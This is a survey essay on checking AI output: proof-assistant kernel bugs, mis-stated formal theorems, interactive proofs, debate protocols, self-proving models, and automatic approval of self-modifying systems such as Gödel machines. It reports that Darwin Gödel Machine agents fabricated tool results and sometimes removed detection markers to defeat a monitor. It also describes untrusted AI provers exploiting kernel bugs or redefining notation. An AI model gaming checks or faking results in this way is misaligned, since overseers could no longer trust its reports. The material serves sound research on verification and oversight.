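Paulson concluded that independent checkers bring little benefit for the resources they use. He knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and he compared storing proof objects for them to towing a spare car that also breaks down. He prefers kernels that assume very little. In HOL Light and similar systems, features such as recursive data types are built outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in them cannot produce a false theorem. Lean handles more of these features inside the kernel, where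 the Collatz bug and several later ones occurred.

Paulson's argument for smaller kernels is strong, but the evidence on independent checkers soon changed. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the additional bugs Selsam's search had found by then. The August 21 release notes describe two more false proofs that the official kernel accepted and nanoda rejected. These proofs came from deliberate attacks, which are also a concern when checking proofs from an untrusted AI.

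The same release notes describe another false proof that both kernels accepted because they had the same kind of bug. Errors can coincide for several reasons:

- Programmers may copy code. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types was a translation of the official one.
- Different kernels may use the same software underneath. The memory error was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every running Lean program, so nanoda was unaffected. An older version of a widely used arithmetic library could also cause wrong results in any kernel that relied on it.
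- A proof may exploit a different bug in each kernel. The Collatz disproof did this. The expression that the official kernel failed to check was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

The last possibility means one should not simply multiply error rates. If two kernels each independently accepted one in a thousand invalid proofs, about one in a million would pass both. A searcher that made ten million invalid attempts would still get about ten past both, and one that learned from its successes would need fewer attempts.

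Lean's developers have responded with more kernels and more verification. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The theorem states that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, assuming that the set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, so confidence in con-leche depends partly on the kernel it is meant to improve on.

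The theorem rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but the compiler or runtime could still contain bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's runtime and Rust's are unlikely to share exactly the same bug. Since October 2026 Lean has shipped with nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron as well as the official kernel, and one command runs them all. Con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura says that the current method does not scale to the largest AI-generated projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

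All these kernels implement the same logic. If that logic were inconsistent, they could all correctly accept a proof of falsehood.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement matches what someone meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

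This mistake would do little harm, because a sound kernel would never accept a proof of the false statement. A statement that is easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five collections of problems used to test AI provers, and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Automated checks raised 4,833 warnings, some of them about copies of the same problem. In 398 cases, Lean confirmed a defect, such as a counterexample or assumptions that contradict each other.

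A formal theorem is worthless if its assumptions contradict each other. One problem assumed that a sequence has no period smaller than N. The formal version also ruled out a period of 0, but under Lean's definition every sequence has period 0, so no sequence could satisfy the assumptions and the theorem was trivial to prove. Lean also defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, which can change the meaning of a formula without producing an error message. After correcting some of the problems, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that defects had made some provers' scores too high and others too low.

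An untrusted searcher can also change what a statement means. In Rute's example, a file redefines the plus sign as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid, and Lean misleadingly displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. Comparator guards against this by having the user write the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. It then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for any proof that may be "malicious", including unreviewed proofs by AI.

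The user still has to get the trusted statement right, which can be a large task. Xena discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced in 2026. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Understanding the formal statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in an AI-generated library. The author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is some evidence, because the theorem would be false if the list left out a group. But if a definition covered too many groups, the theorem would be weaker and the system could still prove it.

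Sometimes the formal statement is correct but does not contain the result readers care about. OpenAI released a large set of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main statement in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the paper's other proofs may be correct, but the kernel has not checked them.

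Software raises the same problem, because someone has to decide which properties to prove. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* examines a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing data under a certain size and then decompressing it gives back the original, but a pair of programs that left all data unchanged would also satisfy it. In 105 million automated tests, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, and it found a way to crash the library through its archive-file reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

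## Interactive proofs: a weak checker questioning a stronger system

A kernel has to process an entire proof, which may run to millions of lines. A checker that can ask questions, some of them chosen at random, can often verify a claim from a few short answers given by a much more powerful system. Complexity theorists call the powerful system a prover and the checker a verifier. Unlike an oracle machine, which uses outside answers without testing them, a verifier guards against false answers by asking questions that a dishonest prover will probably get wrong.

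### Completeness and soundness

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. The verifier is a program that can flip coins and must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The prover may have unlimited computing power. The protocol must meet two conditions:

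- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, some prover can get the verifier to accept it with probability at least 2/3.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it with probability greater than 1/3, whatever strategy it uses.

Repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict makes both kinds of error as rare as desired.

*MIP*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two networks of points joined by lines. To prove that the networks are the same apart from their labels, a prover can show how the points match up. Nobody knows a similarly short kind of proof that works for every pair of networks that differ, but an interactive proof is easy. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are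 the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about the choice, so even an all-powerful prover is right only half the time. A prover who falsely claims that the networks differ therefore has less than one chance in a million of answering correctly in all of 20 rounds.

### The sum-check protocol

Many claims can be restated as claims about the value of an enormous sum. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check such a sum without adding it up.

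Let f(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y. The prover claims that the four values of f where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 9. This is true, since 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. The arithmetic is modulo 101, so only remainders after division by 101 matter.

1. The prover sends the formula 7x + 1 and claims that it equals f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 8 = 9.
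2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say x = 10. The formula gives 71, so the prover must now show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 71.
3. The prover sends 31y + 20 and claims that it equals f(10, y). The verifier checks that 20 + 51 = 71.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say y = 4. The formula gives 144, which is 43 modulo 101. The verifier computes f(10, 4), also gets 43, and accepts.

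Suppose the prover claims that the total is 12. The correct formula, 7x + 1, would fail the first check, so the prover sends 8x + 2 instead, which passes because 2 + 10 = 12. At x = 10 this gives 82 instead of the correct 71, so the prover has another false claim to defend. It sends 32y + 25, which passes because 25 + 57 = 82. At y = 4 this gives 153, or 52 modulo 101. The verifier computes f(10, 4) = 43 and rejects.

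The prover would have escaped detection in the first round only if the verifier had picked x = 100, where 8x + 2 and 7x + 1 agree. Katz notes as background in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. Two different straight-line formulas therefore agree for at most one of the 101 numbers. Since the prover must send each formula before it learns that round's random number, a false claim survives both rounds with probability at most 2/101.

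The protocol saves the verifier work when f has many variables. With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the protocol takes 100 rounds and the verifier evaluates f only once, at a random point, as a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains. If f contains no squares or higher powers and the modulus is a prime near 2⁶¹ instead of 101, a lying prover's chance of convincing the verifier is below 10⁻¹⁶.

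### What a single prover can establish

A logical formula becomes a polynomial if "A and B" is written as A × B and "not A" as 1 − A, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Summing the polynomial over all combinations of truth values counts those that make the formula true. If sum-check confirms that the count is 0, the verifier can conclude that none of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations works without being given a list of them.

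Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponential time. In principle, a prover could convince a verifier that no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has fewer than a million symbols.

This method could not cover proofs of every length. Given enough time, a program with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation and calculate the verifier's highest chance of accepting. Every problem with a single-prover interactive proof is therefore computable, which rules out the halting problem.

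### Two provers that share entanglement

A verifier can learn more by questioning two provers separately, as police do with suspects, since neither knows what the verifier asked the other. Two provers that use no quantum effects can establish any claim whose proof takes at most exponential time to check.

Entangled quantum particles produce correlated measurement results even when they are far apart, although nobody can use them to send messages. One might expect entanglement mainly to help the provers coordinate their lies. But Ji and colleagues proved that it also lets honest provers establish much more, a result known as MIP* = RE. RE is the class of problems for which a program can confirm every "yes" answer by a search that eventually ends. For any program M, one can quickly write down a game in which the verifier asks each prover one question and then decides whether they win:

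- If M halts, the provers have a strategy that wins with probability 1.
- If M never halts, no strategy wins with probability greater than 1/2.

Anyone can confirm that M halts by running it, but this may take longer than the universe has existed. In the game, the verifier's work depends on the length of M, not on how long M runs. The provers need more entanglement the longer M runs.

The same game cannot show that M never halts, since the provers may lose only because they played badly. No other game of this kind can confirm in general that a program never halts. An algorithm can search through larger and larger entangled strategies and will eventually find one that wins often enough, if one exists. If such games could confirm that programs never halt, this search would confirm it too, and running each program alongside its search would solve the halting problem. So if PA were inconsistent,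 provers could convince a polynomial-time verifier of it, but the method provides no matching test of consistency.

This limit depends on how one describes entanglement. Ji and colleagues give each prover a separate quantum system. In the more general commuting-operator model, both provers measure a single system, provided only that the order of their measurements makes no difference. Lin (2025) proved in *MIPco=coRE* that this kind of entanglement reverses the result, so a verifier can be convinced that a program never halts but not, in general, that it halts. This is because a known algorithm calculates ever tighter upper bounds on the provers' chance of winning, and so eventually identifies any game they cannot win.

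Lin's theorem does not show how to build such provers. No one knows whether nature allows anything that the first model does not. In theory, one could find out by playing a game that distinguishes the two models, but Lin notes that the known example has question and answer sets of size around 10²⁰.

### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using competing provers. Two AI systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The systems train by playing against copies of themselves, and each tries only to win.

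In one example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would not have thought of the passport but can assess each point once someone raises it. The debate follows only one line of argument because a skilled opponent will attack the weakest point.

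Debate can also settle questions far too large for the judge. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes are below 2¹⁰⁰. She also has to state how many lie in the lower half of that range, which determines the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then divides it in the same way. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that debates of polynomial length before a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly.

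Whether debate works with real judges depends on what "AI safety via debate" calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper reports a small experiment in which two agents disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed and took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that judged from those pixels alone. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's value, a restriction that people arguing in ordinary language do not face.

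### Debating sentences of arithmetic

In the PSPACE theorem, a debate corresponds to a sentence with alternating quantifiers. Alice wins if there is a statement x such that, for every reply y by Bob, there is a further statement z, and so on, that leads the judge to agree with her. If the judge has unlimited time and the debaters may name numbers of any size, the same game covers every arithmetical sentence. Alice defends the sentence by choosing a number for each "there exists", and Bob attacks it by choosing a number for each "for all". Once every variable has a value, the judge calculates who has won.

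For the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, Bob names a number and Alice names a pair of twin primes beyond it. Alice can always answer if the claim is true, but if it is false, Bob can name a number that no pair exceeds. With perfect players, Alice therefore wins exactly when the claim is true, and the judge only has to check her two primes. Using games like this, a computable judge could learn any arithmetical truth, including those that a halting oracle cannot settle.

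Computable debaters cannot play perfectly in general. If they could, an ordinary program could run both debaters and the judge, and so decide every sentence of arithmetic. The problem already arises with the consistency of PA, where Bob's only move is to name a proof of 0 = 1. If he names none, Alice wins, either because no such proof exists or because Bob failed to find it.

The wrong side can even be sure of winning. For example, it is true that every program either halts after some number of steps or never halts. To dispute this, Bob chooses a program. Alice replies either with a number of steps within which it halts or with "never", and after "never" Bob may name a number of steps within which it halts. Suppose Alice is a program that always replies, and Bob knows its code. As in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, Bob can choose a program that halts if Alice says "never"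 and runs forever if Alice gives a number. If Alice says "never", Bob runs the program to find the number of steps, so he wins every time even though the sentence he disputes is true.

An interactive proof is sound against every prover, but a debate is reliable only if the side defending the truth argues well enough.

### Debaters with limited time

Even a computable question may require too much work from the honest debater. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* discusses obfuscated arguments, in which a debater splits a false claim into many parts such that only one part is wrong and neither side can find it. For example, suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that x is prime because none of a thousand ranges of smaller numbers contains a factor. Bob can use a quick test to show that x is not prime. But if factoring x is too hard for both debaters, Bob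 doesn't know which range to challenge, and a random choice will probably be wrong. The paper proposes that Bob estimate how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to find the false one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by restricting the questions to computations that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. Each computation has T steps, some of which require a human judgment. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even if the liar has unlimited time. The number of human judgments stays constant however large T is.

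A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), showed that the judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits for a calculation made up of s elementary logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation. The judge reads the location that Bob names, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the result and two inputs at that location. For about a million operations, this comes to 23 bits.

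Human judgments vary, so the 2023 paper also has a version for random answers. In its example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out as flawed, predicting that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob objects, human raters decide, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The number of ratings needed does not depend on the length of the review, but it grows with the square of K, a measure of how much small changes in the probabilities of individual judgments can affect the final result. The constants are so large that, for K = 1, the published protocol would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed judgment, so nobody could run it with people as it stands.

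### A single prover and human judgment

Debate requires two systems of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this requirement unrealistic and ask whether a single prover could be enough.

The proof that IP = PSPACE does not work for computations that consult an oracle such as human judgment. In the last step of sum-check, the verifier evaluated f at x = 10, although x originally stood for 0 or 1. It could do this because f is a formula. But if x records whether a contract contains a certain clause, a lawyer cannot assess the contract with x = 10.

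No single-prover protocol can work for every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on a thousand unpredictable answers all being right, the verifier has to check all thousand. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their most efficient protocol for this case works roughly as follows:

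1. The prover lists all its questions to the oracle with their answers, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can no longer change the list without detection.
2. The prover gives a short proof that the computation, using the answers on the list, leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier asks to see randomly chosen entries and puts those questions to the oracle.

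If more than 1 percent of the answers in a list are wrong, 459 random checks will find an error with at least 99 percent probability, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten billion. Errors in 1 percent or fewer of the answers do not affect the result.

This protocol is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, since a prover with unlimited computing power could forge the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues give another protocol that is sound against every prover, but it takes more rounds and may need more questions to the oracle. They also show that one question is enough if the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, which is a natural assumption for a suitably encoded database but not for human judgment.

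Chen and colleagues consider robustness natural for human judgment, because a result that a few human errors could overturn would not mean much anyway. That is reasonable for a survey of many studies, but it fits their opening example, a long legal contract, less well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same example and mention that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

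Similar spot checks could help auditors of AI systems. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) considers a company that claims a certain accuracy for its model. Estimating the accuracy to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 evaluations. The auditor can instead choose the test cases, have the company report the results, and repeat only about 100 of the evaluations, ignoring constant factors. To shift the average by a percentage point, the company would have to falsify about one result in a hundred, so the auditor would probably notice. The check works whatever strategy the company uses, but it becomes harder if the two sides often disagree in good faith about how to score an answer.

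These protocols assume that the verifier carries out each check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a human verifier who makes mistakes. If each check, including the verifier's errors, lets a false claim pass at most half the time, seven checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than 1 percent, whatever the AI does. But if an honest AI and its verifier together handle each check correctly only 95 percent of the time, a true claim may have a 70 percent chance of passing all seven. Adding checks therefore reduces the chance of accepting a false claim but increases the chance of rejecting a true one.

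### Training models to prove their answers

The theorems show that suitable provers exist, but a neural network still has to learn to be one. In *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) train Self-Proving models, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verification program. Their test case is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, where a correct answer has a short proof. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, which divides both numbers. Since 3 × 30 − 84 = 6, any number that divides both also divides 6 and so cannot be larger than 6.

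The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, in two ways. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of successful proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it produces its own attempts and learns from those that the verifier accepts. Paper Notes' summary, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (the paper's earlier title), reports that the model gave a correct answer with an accepted proof 96 percent of the time when its training examples also contained intermediate steps.

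That 96 percent is an average over random inputs, and the model might do much worse on some kinds of input. The verifier's soundness, however, holds for every input and every prover, including a model trained to deceive it. So when the model fails, the user gets no proven answer but does not accept a false one. A proof assistant's kernel gives the same protection against an unreliable searcher. In both cases, someone has to have written a sound verifier for the task.

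For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a verifier. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) therefore train the verifier as well. They tested several protocols on a toy version of the problem of telling networks apart, and on a task where a weaker language model had to decide whether a program met its specification by questioning a stronger model it could not trust. Some of the protocols add a second prover that the verifier can question separately. With ideal players, this extends what the verifier can check from problems in PSPACE to claims with exponentially long proofs.

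A trained verifier does not have the same guarantee. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish between minimising its average error and minimising its error on the worst input. Ordinary training minimises average error, so the resulting verifier may be right about nearly all programs and still accept a particular piece of malicious code every time. For safety, they would prefer to minimise the worst-case error, but training can find the worst case only among the examples in the training set. They also prove that in an earlier, simpler training game, the players' best strategies need not form a valid proof system.

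Experiments with language models so far give moderate support for debate. Hammond and Adam-Day report that Zachary Kenton and colleagues found debate more accurate than having a single model argue its case to a weaker judge, but only slightly more accurate than letting the judge answer alone. Those debaters had not been trained to debate. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters, and judges became more accurate in debates but not when they heard a single model. Both results are averages over sets of questions, so they do not rule out an argument that would mislead the judge every time.

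## Automatic approval of an AI's changes to itself

A verifier can check changes to an AI system as well as its answers. A system that rewrites itself may propose more changes than people can review, in which case a program has to decide which to accept. This program, the approver, takes the current system and a proposed new version, always halts, and either accepts or rejects the change. It can require a proof that the change is beneficial or run tests.

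### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part acts in the world while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that the designer supplies about the hardware, the rewards and costs, the environment, ordinary mathematics and probability, the program's initial code, and the utility function it should maximise.

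The machine rewrites itself once it has proved that doing so now has a higher expected utility than continuing with its present program. The present program would keep searching, so the comparison takes into account any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each proved rewrite globally optimal. In one of his examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to find the best route, but it can prove that setting off now is better than planning for longer.

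Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true of the hardware and the world. A consistent theory can prove falsehoods, as PA plus "PA is inconsistent" does, so a rewrite with a valid proof could still do harm. The machine also adds what it reads from its own memory as new theorems. If an axiom states that a certain input never arrives, and that input then arrives, the theory becomes inconsistent and proves that every rewrite is beneficial. Schmidhuber points out that axioms giving only probabilities avoid some of these contradictions.

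The machine may replace its axioms or its utility function, but only if it can prove from the old ones that the change is an improvement. If the designer left something important out of the utility function, the machine has no reason to add it. If repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher and most of its other software. Rewriting the proof searcher also raises the Löbian obstacle, because the machine would have to show that whatever its successor proves beneficial is in fact beneficial.

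A Gödel machine also has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Some proofs are easy. Doubling the speed of a frequently used subroutine, for example, is almost certainly worth the brief time the change takes, and the machine can prove this without calculating the exact utility with or without the change. It is much harder to prove that a new tool will help a program built around a neural network.

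### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model itself never changes, but the agent can rewrite the code around it. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that have high scores and few offspring.
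2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

An agent can therefore join the archive with a lower score than its parent. Its score affects only how often the system picks it later. This proved useful, since the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents.

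Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A separate run raised the share from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned to edit single lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the modifications, and it was also worse when the system kept only the latest version. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 percent of the Polyglot tasks, so the gains did not come only from fitting one test. It also did better than the original agent when both used a different language model.

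Another experiment showed how agents can game a test. The language model sometimes made up results for a tool it had never run, such as a list of passed tests. The researchers scored agents on preventing this. They added markers to the record whenever an agent actually used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text revealed a fake. The Decoder reports that in some cases the system removed the markers, which defeated the detector without stopping the fakes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues hid the detection code from the agents because gaming was more common when the agents could see it.

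Later systems have changed how agents are scored and how much of themselves they can rewrite. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the Huxley Gödel Machine, which estimates the long-term value of an agent's whole line of descendants, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops the evaluators along with the agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes its modifications, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not fully do.

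All these systems still depend on some measure of success. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that the test limits how good a self-improving agent can become. The problem is older than language models. In the 1980s, a program called EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb but relied on its user to discard the unproductive ones, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes.

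### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no approver, whatever test it uses, is right about every possible change. They treat systems as programs and use a simple true score. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A change is an improvement if it raises this score. An approver is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

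No approver is both sound and complete. Suppose one were, and let the current system p be a program that outputs 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that uses its own code to run the approver on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the approver accepts and 1 if it rejects.

- If the approver accepts q, then q scores 0, so the approver has accepted a change that is not an improvement.
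- If the approver rejects q, then q scores 1, so the approver has rejected an improvement.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, as long as some program scores higher than another.

One might ask only for a searcher that looks through a list of proposals and returns an improvement if there is one. It may even read the code of the program that produces the list. Moser and colleagues construct a list in which every entry except the first is p. The first entry runs the searcher on that same list, then outputs 0 if the searcher chooses it and 1 otherwise. If the searcher chooses the first entry, it has chosen a program that scores 0. If it does not, the first entry is an improvement that the searcher has missed.

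Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about approvers nearly restates Rice's theorem. Once p is fixed, being better than p is a property of what a program computes, so Rice's theorem already shows that no program can decide it in every case. They say they add an explicit program that defeats the approver, the theorem about searchers, and conditions that restore the guarantees.

I think the theorem about searchers adds less than they suggest. Given a list in which every entry is q, a successful searcher would return q exactly when q is an improvement. It would therefore also be a sound and complete approver, so Rice's theorem rules out both.

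Letting the approver flip coins does not help, even if it may be wrong with probability up to 1/3. An ordinary program could simulate the approver on every sequence of flips and give the more likely answer. That program would be a sound and complete approver, which is impossible. An approver that remembers earlier proposals also fails, because the original argument applies to it in each state its memory can be in.

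The theorems assume that the approver is a program, so they do not cover an approver that consults a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated process. But the theorems' limited scope does not show that a person would decide correctly. If a program could compute the person's answers, the theorems would apply to the person and the approver together.

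### Bounded evaluation and score drift

The guarantees hold again if the approver only has to judge what a program does within a fixed number of steps, T. The bounded score is 1 if the program halts within T steps and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. If the number of proposals and the time for producing each one are also limited, a searcher can test them all and will find an improvement in the bounded score if one exists. The earlier trick fails because a proposal that runs the whole searcher takes more than T steps and so scores 0.

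Moser and colleagues extend this to agents that interact with a simulated environment. They assume a fixed number of rounds, finitely many possible actions and observations, limited computing time per action, and probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. If the probabilities and rewards can be any real numbers, a program may be unable to tell whether two scores are equal, but it can still restrict itself to changes that improve the score by a clear margin.

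But a series of approved changes can raise the bounded score every time while the true score falls. Take ten tasks, and suppose the system starts by solving them all correctly but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes one task fast and gives up on another:

| Updates | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
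| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An approver that uses the bounded score accepts all five updates, and by that score it is right to do so. No deception by the programs or self-reference is involved. If slow answers are useless, as they may be for a car that has to brake, the bounded score is the right one, but if slow answers still have value, the approver cannot detect the loss.

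Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. This would expose the loss in the example, but a system could still lose abilities that take even longer to show. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted its proposals to the schedule of longer tests.

### Weakening the requirements

A proposer without access to the approver's code cannot deliberately write the program q that defeats it. Moser and colleagues point out that hiding the code only protects against a particular attacker, because q still exists. A proposer may also learn to predict the approver from earlier decisions or from a reviewer's comments.

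They add that the construction fails if the proposals do not depend on the approver at all. Even then, no approver can be both sound and complete if the proposals can still be any program. A proposer that lists every program in order does not use the approver, yet its list eventually includes q. Independence helps only if it also restricts the proposals to programs that the approver can judge correctly.

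Another option is to let the approver reject some improvements. An approver that rejects everything is sound but useless. A better one accepts a change if it comes with a proof of improvement, which a kernel can check. The Gödel machine follows this approach. Its decisions are sound if its axioms are, but they cannot be complete, because proving that a change is an improvement may require proving that the current system never halts, and some true statements of this kind have no proof in a given theory. Moser and colleagues conclude that every such approver misses infinitely many improvements.

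With their simple score, however, this happens only when the current system runs forever. If the current system halts and outputs 0, like the p in their proof, every improvement can easily be proved with a record of the new program halting with output 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the approver now receives the proof instead of having to decide without one.

Safety properties are harder to verify. For example, "The new version never deletes a user's files, whatever its input" is a Π1 statement, which may be true without having a proof. An approver that requires proof may therefore reject a safe change. This may be acceptable, since the system can keep its old version or propose a change that is easier to verify.

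### Complexity and fixed verifiers

Hasan (2026) proposes a different limit on verification in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A text with a simple pattern has low complexity, while most long random texts can't be printed by a program much shorter than the text itself. In Hasan's model, x records an AI's input, its output and a safety policy, and the verifier is a sound theory T that can express statements about policies and complexity.

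Hasan proves that, for all sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n". Suppose T could prove one for n = 1,000,000. A short program could search T's proofs until it found such a statement, and then print x. If the search program takes 10,000 bits, plus about 20 bits for n, then x has a description of about 10,020 bits. But T is sound, so K(x) must be more than 1,000,000, which is a contradiction. Gregory Chaitin used the same idea in 1974 to show that a theory can prove only limited lower bounds on complexity.

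Hasan also assumes that the policy allows a fixed share of all texts of certain lengths, and that these lengths have no upper limit. Some compliant texts must then be very complex, so Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every complex text that complies.

This does not follow, because the theorem concerns proofs that x both complies and is complex. The difficulty lies in proving that x is complex, which verifying safety does not require. For example, suppose the policy requires only that the first bit of a text be 0. Half of all texts comply, including extremely complex ones, and a verifier can certify any of them by reading that bit.

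Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. That may be sensible, but the supposed limit would apply to these proofs too, because Hasan already defines certification as the existence of a proof in T. Fixed verifiers do have real limits, but these come from policies that are hard to decide, such as a rule that a program must never halt, not from the complexity of the cases.

### The introspection threshold

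Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that AI has an "introspection threshold", and that a system can sustain its own improvement only if it can simulate itself and use the results to choose modifications. They start from John von Neumann's work on machines that build copies of themselves. His design included a blueprint of the whole machine, which the machine both followed and copied. He thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while machines above it could build equally or more complex ones.

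What they prove concerns self-modification, not improvement. A system has complete directed self-modification if it can write any text into any part of its code, leave the rest unchanged and keep this ability. They make two assumptions:

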